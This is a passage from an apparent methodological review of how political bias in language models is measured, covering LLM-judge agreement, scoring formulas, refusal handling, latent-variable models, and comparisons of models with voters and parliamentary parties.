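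A vague codebook caused some of the disagreement. When the team added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases for one of the 14 studies, alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the newer models also improved, although two small models got worse. The students had no training and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard for the models to match. Still, given these results, it is hard to treat every difference between a model's code and a human's as the model's mistake.

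Some ambiguity will remain under any codebook, and Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range that reflects it. Suppose coders find that 60 of a model's 100 answers are clearly progressive, 25 are clearly not and 15 could reasonably be coded either way. The progressive share is then between 60% and 75%. For a model near the centre, a range that wide could easily span the midpoint.

High published agreement can also depend on which answers go into the calculation. Dahlberg, Dürlich and colleagues (2026), in *Using Multilingual Language Technology to Classify Open-Ended Survey Responses*, had pairs of native speakers code what people in five countries wrote about democracy. The researchers set aside the most divergent answers, about 300 of 500 in each language, for the two coders to settle together. Kappas for the remaining answers, which were kept unchanged, ranged from 0.70 for Polish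 to 0.99 for Russian. Agreement was lower on the finer categories, so the study used only the broadest ones.

The team then trained a smaller language model on the human codes. For most languages and categories, the share of text the model assigned to a category was within five percentage points of the share the human coders assigned. In Russian, however, the model overstated the share about democracy's outcomes by 15 points, mostly by understating the share about how government works.

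Answers with no real content also cause problems. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three models coded Germans' reasons for taking part in a survey. They did poorly on blank responses and answers such as "don't know", which the human coders had classed as giving no reason. The researchers warn that model coding could therefore produce very different results from human coding. The equivalent for a chatbot is a reply that avoids the question.

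### Why agreement is not validity

Language models often agree with one another more than people do. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that two Claude models matched GPT-5 in 92% and 94% of cases when they graded answers for political even-handedness. Human graders agreed with one another in 85% of cases in a similar evaluation. The models may have applied the instructions more consistently, but they have also learned from similar text, so they may share habits that the instructions don't mention.

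*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a small study of human rights cases, found the second pattern.

The three LLM judges in this 2026 paper were consistent with one another, but their shared pattern of judgments differed from that of the human annotators.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much shared errors reduce the value of extra judges. Their judges chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared the choices with trusted labels. Across ten judges, the errors of any two correlated at 0.21 on average. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

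effective number = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average error correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Stronger models were more accurate, but they shared more of their remaining errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time on one set of tests. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they gave about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different developers did not help much, since these three models' errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors.

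*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss: its nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. About half of these unanimous errors came from choosing the label "contradiction" too readily. The political equivalent would be a panel of judges that all read a balanced answer as mildly progressive.

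Neither study tested political coding, where there is often no trusted label to judge errors against, and the correlations could be higher or lower for stances. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a unanimous panel as settled evidence. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) accepted a code directly whenever three LLM coders matched, which happened for 58.9% of 756 survey answers, and notes that such agreement establishes reliability but not validity. Sending only the disputed answers to a person saves time but misses errors that all the coders share, so people should also check a random sample of the unanimous answers.

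### Tests for a shared political bias

Mirrored answers can expose a bias that all the judges share. The researcher writes pairs of answers with the same structure, length and degree of hedging but opposite political directions. One might end "On balance, a moderate increase in the minimum wage seems reasonable", and the other "On balance, leaving the minimum wage unchanged seems reasonable". On a scale centred on zero, a coder without a tilt should give them equal scores with opposite signs:

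tilt = (score of the answer + score of its mirror image) ÷ 2

If a judge gives the first answer −0.5 and the second 0, its tilt on this pair is −0.25, towards the collective pole. One pair is weak evidence, because no two political arguments are exactly equally strong. The average over many pairs and topics is more informative, especially if people from both political sides have checked that the pairs match. If every judge on a panel has a similar tilt, the median of their scores will still have it.

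Anthropic uses a related method, "Paired Prompts", to test chatbots. It sends requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and compares the replies. Two graders can agree on most pairs and still differ systematically in how they weigh the replies. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude, as one of the graders, marked some pairs as uneven because one reply was more persuasive or had better evidence, and it seemed to put more weight on such differences than the other grader did.

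Another test keeps the text the same and changes its supposed source. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) adapts a 2018 experiment in which human coders judged Austrian political statements. The coders were more likely to rate a statement as positive if it was attributed to the Greens, and as negative if it was attributed to the far-right FPÖ. For the new version, the researchers showed language models each of 200 statements five times, once without a party and once with each of four party names. The same design would work for chatbot answers, with the name of the model or the politics of the user in place of the party.

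Researchers can also recruit coders with different politics. If progressive and traditional coders apply the same codebook and place a model at −0.4 and −0.1, the model is probably on the progressive side, but its distance from the centre depends on who codes the answers. Publishing both figures is more honest than averaging them. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of political neutrality in two online encyclopedias, chose its LLM judges partly for ideological diversity. That is a sensible precaution, but a judge's reputation for leaning left or right is a poor guide to how it will code a hedged answer on pensions. Researchers can measure that directly with mirrored answers.

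## Turning stances into coordinates

After coding, a researcher has a list of stances, one for each answer. Most studies turn the list into a coordinate with some version of this formula:

coordinate = sum of (weight × sign × answer value) ÷ sum of weights

The answer value measures agreement, for example from −1 for "strongly disagree" to +1 for "strongly agree". The sign is the item's polarity, +1 or −1. The weight determines how much the item contributes. The researcher chooses all three, and small changes to them can move the same answers from one side of an axis to the other.

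### Signs, weights and averages

Suppose a model has these average scores on the four topics that POBs assigns to the collective–individual axis. The numbers are invented, and positive scores lean towards the individual pole.

| Topic | Score |
|---|---|
| Free speech | +0.6 |
| Individualism | 0.0 |
| Competition | −0.4 |
| Economic system | −0.5 |

The mean is (0.6 + 0.0 − 0.4 − 0.5) ÷ 4 = −0.075, so the model appears almost exactly in the middle. A researcher who thinks free speech belongs on another axis would leave it out and get a mean of −0.30, a clear collective lean. A researcher who keeps all four topics but gets the sign of the economic one wrong would calculate (0.6 + 0.0 − 0.4 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = +0.175 and call the model mildly individualist.

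The sign error is easy to make with POBs. Kour and colleagues give negative values to whichever side comes first in a topic's name. Three of the names start with the individual side, as in "Competitiveness vs. Cooperation", but "Socialism vs. Capitalism" starts with the collective side. Anyone who averages the published scores has to reverse the sign of that topic's scores first.

When the sign of the economic topic is reversed, the ten models average about 0.15 towards the collective pole, compared with only 0.05 without the reversal. The order of the models changes too. With the reversal, Llama 3.3 70B is the second most collective of the ten, at 0.19, and Qwen 2.5 is the least, at 0.07. Without it, both score 0.05. Kour and colleagues describe Qwen as leaning more towards individualism than the other models, which fits the correct calculation, the one with the reversal.

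Questionnaire designers usually word some statements so that agreement counts towards one pole and others so that it counts towards the opposite pole. This protects the score against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. If all ten items on an axis point the same way, a model that always agrees lands at the extreme, but if five point each way, its agreements cancel out.

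Averaging answers gives weights to questions and topics even when a researcher doesn't intend it. The four topics above have 20 or 21 questions each in POBs, so averaging over questions or over topics gives nearly the same result. On the progressive–traditional axis, though, immigration has 12 questions and surrogacy has 22. Averaging over all the questions gives surrogacy almost twice the influence of immigration, though few people would consider immigration the smaller political issue. Averaging by topic gives the two equal influence, but each immigration question then counts for more, so a badly worded one distorts the result more.

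How designers divide issues into topics also affects how much each issue counts. POBs treats surrogacy and adoption as separate topics, but the models' scores on them correlate at about 0.91, so two of the eight topics on the axis measure much the same thing. Together they make up a quarter of the average. Averaging by topic is still easier to defend, because readers can see the topic scores and reweight them.

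### What a step on the scale is worth

In POBs, "agree" is worth half as much as "strongly agree". This scoring assumes the step from neutral to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", but a Likert scale only orders the options and does not measure the distances between them.

The assumption of equal steps matters most when models differ in how often they choose the outer options. Suppose one model answers "agree" to four items, while another answers "strongly agree" to two and "neutral" to two. With equal steps, both average 0.5. If "agree" is worth 0.3 instead, the first model's average drops to 0.3 and the second's stays at 0.5. If "agree" is worth 0.7, the first model's average rises to 0.7.

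Debevc and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they told models to answer as a centrist. Gemma 3 27B's most probable answer was one of the two outer options on 61% of the economic items without the instruction and on 21% with it. The share of its answers pointing to the economic left fell only from 71% to 64%. The instruction mostly turned strong answers into mild ones, so how far the coordinate moves depends on the value the scoring gives to a mild answer.

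Some studies also apply a cut-off. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) converts the probabilities of a model's stances into a score from −10 to +10, then sorts the scores into four categories with an adjustable threshold. A score of 6 would fall into an outer category if the threshold were 5, but an inner one if it were 7. A simple safeguard is to repeat the calculation with several values for a mild answer and check whether the models stay in the same order.

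### The hidden formula of the Political Compass Test

The PCT's scoring formula is not public (*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, 2025). To infer it, Debevc and colleagues generated 372 random sets of answers to all 62 statements, submitted them to the test's website and recorded the coordinates. They used 322 of the sets to fit a linear model, in which each option adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and tested it on the other 50. On a scale from −10 to +10, the predictions were typically off by about 0.003 points, which leaves little doubt that the formula is linear.

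The reconstruction assigns 18 statements to the economic axis and 43 to the social axis, and none to both. The remaining statement, that a free market needs limits on multinationals' power to create monopolies, has no effect on the coordinates, which Debevc and colleagues confirmed on the website. An earlier reconstruction, in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), has 17 economic and 45 social statements. Apart from the statement with no effect, the two reconstructions assign only one statement differently.

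Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47. The averages differ because each axis is 20 points long, divided among 18 questions on the economic axis and 43 on the social one. An unusual answer to an economic question, such as one about taxes, therefore moves a model more than twice as far on average as an unusual answer to a social question, such as one about astrology. If someone answers at random, the standard deviation is about 2.0 points for the economic coordinate and 1.2 for the social one.

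The same figures imply that the PCT does not space its answer options equally. With equal steps, random answers would give an economic variance of about 3.1, or at most about 3.3 after allowing for differences in span between items, but Debevc and colleagues calculated 3.91. Mild answers probably count for more than they would under equal spacing, making the step between "disagree" and "agree" the largest.

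The signs are just as important. In the standard order, "strongly disagree" comes first, and a model that always picks the first option ends up at about (0, +4.36). The balance of signs explains this better than the larger number of social items, which is the explanation Debevc and colleagues give. Agreement counts towards the right on nine economic items and towards the left on the other nine, so a constant answer cancels out. The social items split 12 to 31, a surplus of 19 in one direction. Each surplus item moves the score by about half its span, or 0.235, and 19 × 0.235 is about 4.5. An even split would have cancelled out however many social items there were.

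The direction of this shift is less certain than its size, and the plus sign may be an error. A positive social score means authoritarian, so the figure implies that disagreeing with everything makes a model look authoritarian. But when Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise, the models agreed more with several authoritarian statements, and all 12 model variants moved towards the authoritarian end. Disagreement was also mostly the libertarian answer in the free-text experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

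Debevc and colleagues remove the effect of option order by running each prompt with the options and their labels in normal and reversed order, then averaging the results. This cancels out a preference for the first option but not a tendency to agree, because "agree" means the same thing wherever it appears in the list.

### Dropping refusals, scoring them as zero or keeping them apart

Refusals have no obvious value in the formula. A researcher can drop them and average the remaining answers, treat them as neutral and score them zero, or record them as a separate kind of response.

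The published POBs scores show how much the treatment of refusals can matter. The topic averages leave out refusals, and GPT-4 Turbo refused about half of the questions on the progressive–traditional axis, while Llama 3.3 70B answered nearly all of them. The table gives each model's average over the eight topics, with positive numbers for the progressive pole. The second column multiplies each topic score by the share of questions answered, which approximates scoring refusals as zero.

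| Model | Refusals dropped | Refusals scored as zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 Turbo scores as the more progressive of the two models when refusals are dropped and as clearly the less progressive when they count as zero. It often declines to take a side, but when it takes one, it is nearly always the progressive side. A user who asks it about abortion will usually get no stance, so its score of 0.80 without refusals exaggerates what that user would see. But its score of 0.39 with refusals counted as zero would look the same if the model had answered every question with a lukewarm "agree".

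Kour and colleagues use different treatments for different purposes. They count refusals as neutral when they measure how strongly a model takes sides, and also when they measure how far apart two models are. For reliability, which compares a model's repeated answers to the same question, they keep refusals apart:

reliability = 1 − average distance between pairs of answers ÷ 2

They assign a refusal the value 0.5*i*, where *i* is the imaginary unit. Ordinary answers lie on a line from −1 to +1, and a refusal sits 0.5 above the midpoint. This puts it 0.5 from a neutral answer, about 0.71 from a mild answer on either side, and about 1.12 from a strong one.

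Suppose a model answers "agree" three times and refuses twice. Dropping the refusals gives a perfect reliability of 1, because the three remaining answers are identical. Counting them as neutral gives 0.85, and Kour and colleagues' method gives 0.79. Their method accounts for the model's switching between answering and refusing, which is the sort of instability a reliability score is meant to detect. The half-point distance is arbitrary, though, and a larger one would lower the score further.

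That method works for distances, but a political axis has only one dimension, so a point can't be placed above the line. The practical equivalent on a map is to plot the average of the answers given and print the refusal rate beside it, by topic if the rates differ. For example, GPT-4 Turbo refused 20% of the adoption questions and 91% of the abortion questions, a difference that a single overall rate would hide.

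### Letting the answers set the weights

In the methods described so far, the researcher chooses the signs and weights. Latent-variable methods instead estimate them from the pattern of answers, on the assumption that a few unobserved traits produce much of that pattern. Principal component analysis summarizes the data without modeling unobserved traits, but researchers often use it for the same purpose.

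The method starts by subtracting each item's average across all respondents, which leaves only the differences between them. It then looks for the set of weights that spreads the respondents out as much as possible:

score = w₁ × (answer 1 − average 1) + w₂ × (answer 2 − average 2) + …

The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread. The resulting score is the first principal component. The second is the combination with the largest remaining spread that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If respondents who support higher taxes also tend to oppose privatization, the two items automatically receive opposite signs. The overall direction is arbitrary, so the researcher must use the weights to decide what to call each end.

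Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, used this method on 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model, in up to six languages, to describe 3,991 politically relevant people. In a new conversation, the same model rated on a five-point scale how favourable each description was. The researchers converted the ratings to evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and averaged them over everyone with a given political tag, such as support for the European Union. This produced 61 averages for each combination of model and language, one for each tag.

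The first component explained 54.7% of the variation and ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which resembles the progressive–traditional axis. The second explained 11.3% and ran from criticism of China to a preference for a free-market world order with several centres of power. It combines economics with geopolitics and does not match the collective–individual axis. Axes defined by the differences between models may therefore not include the second axis of the usual political map.

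This doesn't prove that models lack a collective–individual dimension. Buyl and colleagues measured opinions of people, and a favourable description of Margaret Thatcher may reflect approval of her foreign policy. The tags are also not independent, because one person can carry several. A favourable description of that person raises several averages at once, which makes the first component look stronger.

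A principal component, unlike an ordinary average, describes only how respondents differ. An item that every model answers the same way gets no weight. All ten models in POBs favour LGBTQ+ inclusion, with scores from 0.65 to 0.91, so the topic on which they are most clearly progressive would contribute little to the component. A model that scores zero on the component is average for the group, even if the whole group leans heavily to one side.

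### Item response models

Educational testing uses a different approach, item response theory, which calculates the probability of each answer. The two-parameter model is the usual version for items with two possible answers:

probability of agreeing = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a* × (θ − *b*)))

θ (theta) is the respondent's position on the axis. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to agree or disagree. "The state should own the railways" would have a less extreme *b* than "The state should own all businesses". The item's discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply the probability of agreeing changes around that point.

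If an item has *b* = 0 and *a* = 2, a respondent at −1 agrees 12% of the time and one at +1 agrees 88% of the time, so the answer is informative. If another item has *b* = 0 and *a* = 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so the answer gives little information about where the respondent stands. A negative *a* means that agreement counts towards the other pole, so the model also estimates each item's polarity.

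Software searches for the values of *a*, *b* and θ that best fit all the answers together. The answers don't determine the axis's zero point, unit or direction, so the researcher has to set them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) put language models and US Supreme Court justices on one axis. Its direction was set by assigning the conservative Antonin Scalia to the positive side and the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg to the negative side.

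For Likert scales, the generalized partial credit model applies the same idea to each pair of neighbouring options. Each step has its own threshold, so the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can differ in size from the one before it, and step sizes can vary between items. The model estimates this spacing from the answers, while POBs fixes it in advance.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, the 2025 paper that brought item response theory to political bias in language models, used both item response models in sequence. It tested GPT-3.5, the small Llama 3.2 1B, and a liberal and a conservative version of each, made through further training and a matching instruction. Each of the six language models responded in free text to 105 statements about US politics, 105 times per statement. Another model, Mistral Small, then sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

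The researchers used the two-parameter model to analyse refusals. They gave each statement a difficulty and a discrimination, which describe how it provokes refusals, and gave each run of a model a score for its tendency to avoid answering. (The paper prints the formula with a minus sign in the denominator, which would give impossible probabilities. The standard formula has a plus.) The original GPT-3.5 avoided an answer 92.6% of the time and the original Llama 55.0%, while the four altered versions did so between 0.4% and 12.6% of the time. The statement that government should put opportunities for economic growth before economic equality contributed most to the avoidance score.

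The partial credit model then estimated a left–right position from the remaining answers. Both original language models scored between their liberal and conservative versions, and the researchers conclude that unaltered models are less biased than earlier studies suggest.

Separating refusing from leaning is the best part of this design because it avoids the choice between 0.80 and 0.39 described above. The conclusion about the lean is much weaker. GPT-3.5 took a position on only about eight of the 105 statements in a typical run, and those eight are unlikely to be a random sample. It landed between a model built to be liberal and one built to be conservative, but a moderately left-wing model would land there too. The researchers acknowledge that their results depend heavily on which baseline models they chose.

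Item response models can also detect items that work differently for different groups, a problem psychometricians call differential item functioning. Suppose two language models have the same overall position on the collective–individual axis, but one comes from a family whose training discourages criticism of state-owned companies. That model will agree with "State-owned companies serve the public well" more often than the other. The item then measures the family's training as well as the model's position on the axis, which distorts comparisons between families.

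To test for this, a researcher fits the model once with the same *a* and *b* for all families and once with separate values for each family, then checks whether the separate values predict the answers clearly better. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* lists such tests as an advantage of the method, but its main results use the same pair of values for both families on each statement. With only two families, a difference between them would be hard to distinguish from a quirk of GPT-3.5.

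### Whether a few related models can reveal a dimension

Averaging the items on an axis makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. Researchers check this for human questionnaires with hundreds or thousands of respondents, but studies of language models often have only about ten.

A strong first component is partly a result of having so few models. POBs has 83 questions on its collective–individual axis. With thousands of respondents and unrelated questions, each component would explain about 1% of the variation. Ten models can produce at most nine components, which together explain all the variation, so the average component explains 11% even if the questions are unrelated.

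Kour and colleagues published topic scores that allow a more direct check. Across the ten models, the first principal component of the four topics explains about 59% of the variation once the topics are put on the same scale, and all four have weights of the same sign. Unrelated topics would give about 25% in a large sample. However, this apparent support for a single axis depends heavily on one model. The table shows how free speech versus social harmony correlates with the other three topics. On every topic, a higher score is closer to the collective pole.

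| Correlation of free speech with | All ten models | Without Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Competitiveness | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Socialism | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Without Mistral Large, free speech has almost no weight in the first component, and the little it has is in the opposite direction from the one expected. The link between individualism and socialism changes less, from 0.77 with all ten models to 0.74 without Mistral Large. These results are some evidence for a narrower axis about the economy and individual responsibility, but hardly any evidence that free speech belongs on it.

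Repeated runs do not solve the problem. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* counts its 630 runs as respondents, which satisfies its rule of thumb of five per item. But 105 runs of one model are more like one person filling in a form 105 times than like 105 people. Related models also add less information than their number suggests, because they share training data and methods. In this study, the researchers had trained four of the six models to differ from left to right, so items whose answers followed that training would have formed a left–right dimension whether or not ordinary models have one.

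Buyl and colleagues offer better evidence because their models are far more diverse, coming from 17 organizations with very different markets and governments. A dimension that appears across all of them is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one training method. Even among the American models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok differed along familiar lines. Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. But the analysis treats each language version of a model as a separate respondent, and versions in Western languages were on the progressive side. The first component therefore partly separates languages, so 54.7% is an overestimate of how well one dimension would separate the models in a single language.

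Another solution is to derive the axis from people's answers. Aldahoul and colleagues combined the answers of 60,000 American voters to 46 policy questions with those of 41 models. The first component explained 32% of the variation. If the questions were unrelated, each component would explain about 2%. Because the voters vastly outnumber the models, their answers determine the weights, and adding or removing a model barely changes the axis.

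The left–right dimension is well established for voters, but the models' answers may not follow it. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion and strongly conservative ones on policing. Of the eight models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared topic by topic, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini on climate. A single left–right position for each model would not have predicted these differences, though some of them could be chance, because there were fewer than six questions per topic on average.

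The study's measure of ideological consistency is less informative than it looks. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1 and calculated the variance of a respondent's answers. The models averaged 0.60, about the same as strong partisans (0.61) and lower than the median voter (0.79), which the researchers take as a sign that the models are unusually consistent. But when every answer is +1 or −1, the variance follows from the average:

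variance = 1 − average²

A variance of 0.60 means that about 82% of the answers fall on one side. The measure restates how far a model leans and adds no evidence that its answers form a coherent ideology. This overlap also casts doubt on another finding, that training a base model into a chat model makes its politics more coherent as well as more liberal, because moving the average away from zero automatically lowers the variance. The researchers' second measure, the precision of the θ estimates in a two-parameter model, has the same weakness, because it depends only on the estimated position when everyone answers the same questions.

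A stronger test compares how a model ranks on different sets of questions. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was among the most conservative models when it voted on bills as a member of Congress and among the most liberal when it answered the survey as a voter. If one dimension explained its answers in both settings, its rank should have stayed roughly the same. The change of role may have caused the difference, since Aldahoul and colleagues describe their results as positions that models express in a particular role. Either way, its rank in one setting did not predict its rank in the other.

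The item-level results of Debevc and colleagues suggest a middle position. On the PCT's economic axis, 71% of Gemma 3 27B's most probable answers pointed left, as did 67% of the largest Qwen model's. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from answering without regard to content, so the lean doesn't come only from a few heavily weighted items. But roughly three in ten answers pointed right, and the coordinate doesn't show which ones.

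A researcher would need many models from separate families to show that a set of items forms one dimension in language models. They could estimate the weights with one family left out, use them to predict that family's answers to items it had not yet been given, and repeat this for each family. For a study of ten models or fewer, fixed weights and a published key are safer than estimated weights, with the topic scores printed next to the average.

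## The centre of the map and comparison with people

"Centre" has four common meanings: the zero of the scale, the average position of a population, the midpoint between the main parties, and a way of answering that favours neither side. A coordinate of −0.2 puts a model to one side of the scale's zero, but readers of a chart usually take that zero for the political centre.

Suppose a country's political axis runs from −10 (collective) to +10 (individual), with the average voter at −2 and the two main parties at −7 and +5. A model at −1 is on the collective side of zero, on the individual side of the average voter, and halfway between the parties. Its position doesn't determine how it responds when a user asks about the minimum wage. It could set out the cases for and against raising it, or it could urge every user to support a small increase, which would be a moderate position but not neutral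 conduct.

Most of a real electorate can fall on one side of a scale's zero. In Voter Study Group's *Political Divisions in 2016 and Beyond* (2017), the political scientist Lee Drutman placed American voters on an economic and a social axis. According to the broadcaster CBS, 45% were liberal on both axes, 29% leaned left on economics but right on social issues, and 4% did the reverse. About 74% were therefore left of zero on economics, but only 49% on social issues. A model at the economic zero would appear centrist on a chart, although it would be to the right of about three-quarters of these voters.

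Where zero falls on an axis depends on the questions. New America's *In Search of the American Center* describes Drutman's economic axis as covering welfare, entitlements, trade and inequality, and questions about popular benefits will tend to put most people on the left. Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* concedes that critics can accuse any method of having its own calibration bias, and combines four methods into one score to reduce the problem. This helps if the four zeros are off in different directions, but not if they are all off in the same direction.

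### Scores near zero

A model can also score zero without having a political position. Debevc and colleagues averaged over normal and reversed option orders, so a model that picks options at random, or always picks the first one listed, should score (0, 0) on the PCT.

Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the eight models tested, landed near that point because its strong answers leaned left and right equally often and cancelled out. Its most probable answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on about 79% of the economic items and 78% of the social ones, the highest shares of any model tested.

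Someone with strong opinions from both camps could produce the same pattern. Asking the model to play a role helps tell the two apart. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a left-libertarian, 84% of its economic answers and 94% of its social answers pointed in the requested direction. Gemma 3 1B stayed at about 50% in every role and on both axes, which strongly suggests that it was not responding to the content of the statements.

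When the models were given no role, the share of economic answers pointing left rose with size in both families, starting from 50% for the smallest Gemma model and 55% for the smallest Qwen model. At least part of this apparent leftward movement on a chart happens because the bigger models respond to the statements at all.

When the larger models are told to answer as a centrist, their answers don't match the PCT's zero either. Gemma 3 27B still gave the libertarian answer on 71% of the social items in that role, compared with 70% when it had no role. Debevc and colleagues note that the PCT has been online since 2001, apparently without substantial revision, and see no reason to treat its zero as the average opinion of any present-day public.

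### The Economist's comparison with people

In June 2026, *The Economist* published a comparison of 25 frontier models with human survey respondents. Its first map used the World Values Survey, with one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. The blog post *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026), which quotes the article at length, reports that most models fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map. Most Western democracies are also in that quarter, but the models were generally further out than they were.

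*AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026) placed Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash furthest towards self-expression. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were in nearly the same place, although one comes from San Francisco and the other from Hangzhou. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which come from the same company, were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. Grok was apart from the others, self-expressive but traditional.

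A model can be further out on an axis than every national average and still be less extreme than many people. Suppose the highest national average is 1.5, and scores within that country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A model at 2.5 would be beyond every national average, but about 16% of people in that country would score higher than the model.

*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft by Han and Liu, uses an item response model to put language models and individual people on a common scale. The human data came from about 6,800 respondents in the United States, Taiwan and mainland China, interviewed for the seventh wave of the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. Han and Liu asked four language models 260 of the same questions, and the models still ended up in different places from the people. If *The Economist* took its national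 averages from the same survey wave, it compared models from 2026 with opinions from several years earlier.

*The Economist*'s second map compared the models with American voters in 2020. It used questions from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of the American electorate, and adapted Drutman's method for placing people on an economic and a social axis. His social axis covers abortion, transgender rights, race, gender, immigration and Islam. The questions that make up such an index can change from one report to the next. A later Voter Study Group report, based on interviews from late 2018 and early 2019, built its economic index from questions on welfare, inequality, taxation and regulation, and paired it with an index on immigration alone.

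Every model on the American map was closer to Joe Biden's voters than to Donald Trump's. Only DeepSeek V3.2 was socially conservative, and all the others favoured affirmative action for women and minorities. The Grok models were nearer the centre on economics but as socially liberal as the rest, even though Grok was on the traditional side of the first map, where religion counts for more.

A single respondent being closer to Biden's voters is unremarkable, since about half the electorate presumably was too. It is striking that all 25 models were on the same side when voters were split. But the models had similar training, so they provide far less independent evidence than 25 randomly chosen voters would.

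The average also depends on the country. McIntyre (2026), in *The world’s leading AI models may be more Canadian than American*, reports that Transformer Lab, a Toronto company, found leading models closer to Canadian than to American public opinion on a range of social and political questions. Karlgren (2026), in *Forskare*, reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tested six models and found five in the middle of Swedish politics, while the sixth deviated sharply. These studies used different questions and models, so their results can't be combined into one map. But a model could easily be left of the average American and close to the average Swede, so a claim that it "leans left" is incomplete without a country and a year.

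### Votes on parliamentary motions

Another way to locate a model is to compare it with political parties. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 real motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. The researchers instructed the models to vote for or against each motion, and also allowed abstention in the Spanish test. They showed the models only the part of each motion that proposed an action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language.

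They then compared the models' votes with those of 15 Dutch, nine Norwegian and ten Spanish parties. To draw a map, they used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties from 0 to 10 on an economic left–right axis and on the GAL–TAN axis. They fitted a regression to predict the parties' ratings from their votes. When they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from the rest, the predictions explained 81% to 97% of the variation. They then applied the regression to the models' votes.

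In all three countries, the models voted most often with left-wing and green parties and least often with conservative and far-right ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are centre-left on economics and progressive on social issues. Their Dutch map, which is based on the same votes, fits that description poorly. It places the models around the middle of both scales, at roughly 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on GAL–TAN, while the progressive Dutch parties score 1 to 2 on GAL–TAN.

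Part of the explanation could be that some models are too ready to vote "for". A model that supports nearly every motion will agree most with the parties that support the most motions, whatever their politics. In Spain, the models formed an almost straight diagonal line on the map, which the formula would produce if they differed mainly in one respect, such as how often they voted "for". Researchers could test this by adding to the map an imaginary member of parliament who supports every motion. The formula may also misplace models even though it places parties accurately, because parties vote in consistent blocs and a model may combine votes that no party would.

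Votes have advantages over a questionnaire. There are thousands of them, politicians wrote the motions for their own purposes, and the researchers included every motion from a given period instead of choosing a few dozen statements. Readers can also compare each model with parties they know.

But a party's votes reflect its circumstances as well as its values. A governing party may reject a motion it likes because its coalition partner objects, and an opposition party may support one that it would never have to fund. A model has no partners, voters or budget. The midpoint between 15 parties is also hard to define, since a simple average gives a party with three seats as much influence as one with thirty. Finally, the results may not hold for the chatbots people use now, because the models in this study were old or small. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several models with 7 to 9 billion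 parameters.

### Position and neutral conduct

Chen and colleagues also ran a test that needs no centre. They told the model that a motion came from a particular party and measured how its support changed:

entity bias = (share supported with the party named − share supported with no party named) × 100%

Most models became less supportive of the same motion when it was attributed to a conservative or far-right party, and GPT-4o mini's support fell sharply in all three countries. A chatbot that judges identical proposals differently by party is not treating the parties equally, wherever it is placed on the map. However, a sponsor's name can be a legitimate clue to a vague motion's purpose, and human legislators use it that way.

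Charts often blur the distinction between moderate views and neutrality. *Political bias in AI*, a June 2026 map of six models by the company Trakkr, tells readers that "the closer to the middle, the more neutral it reads". But a model near the middle may consistently promote moderate views, and one far from the middle may keep its views out of its answers.

In the weeks around the American midterm elections of 2026, the research studio Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily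 Democratic ones.

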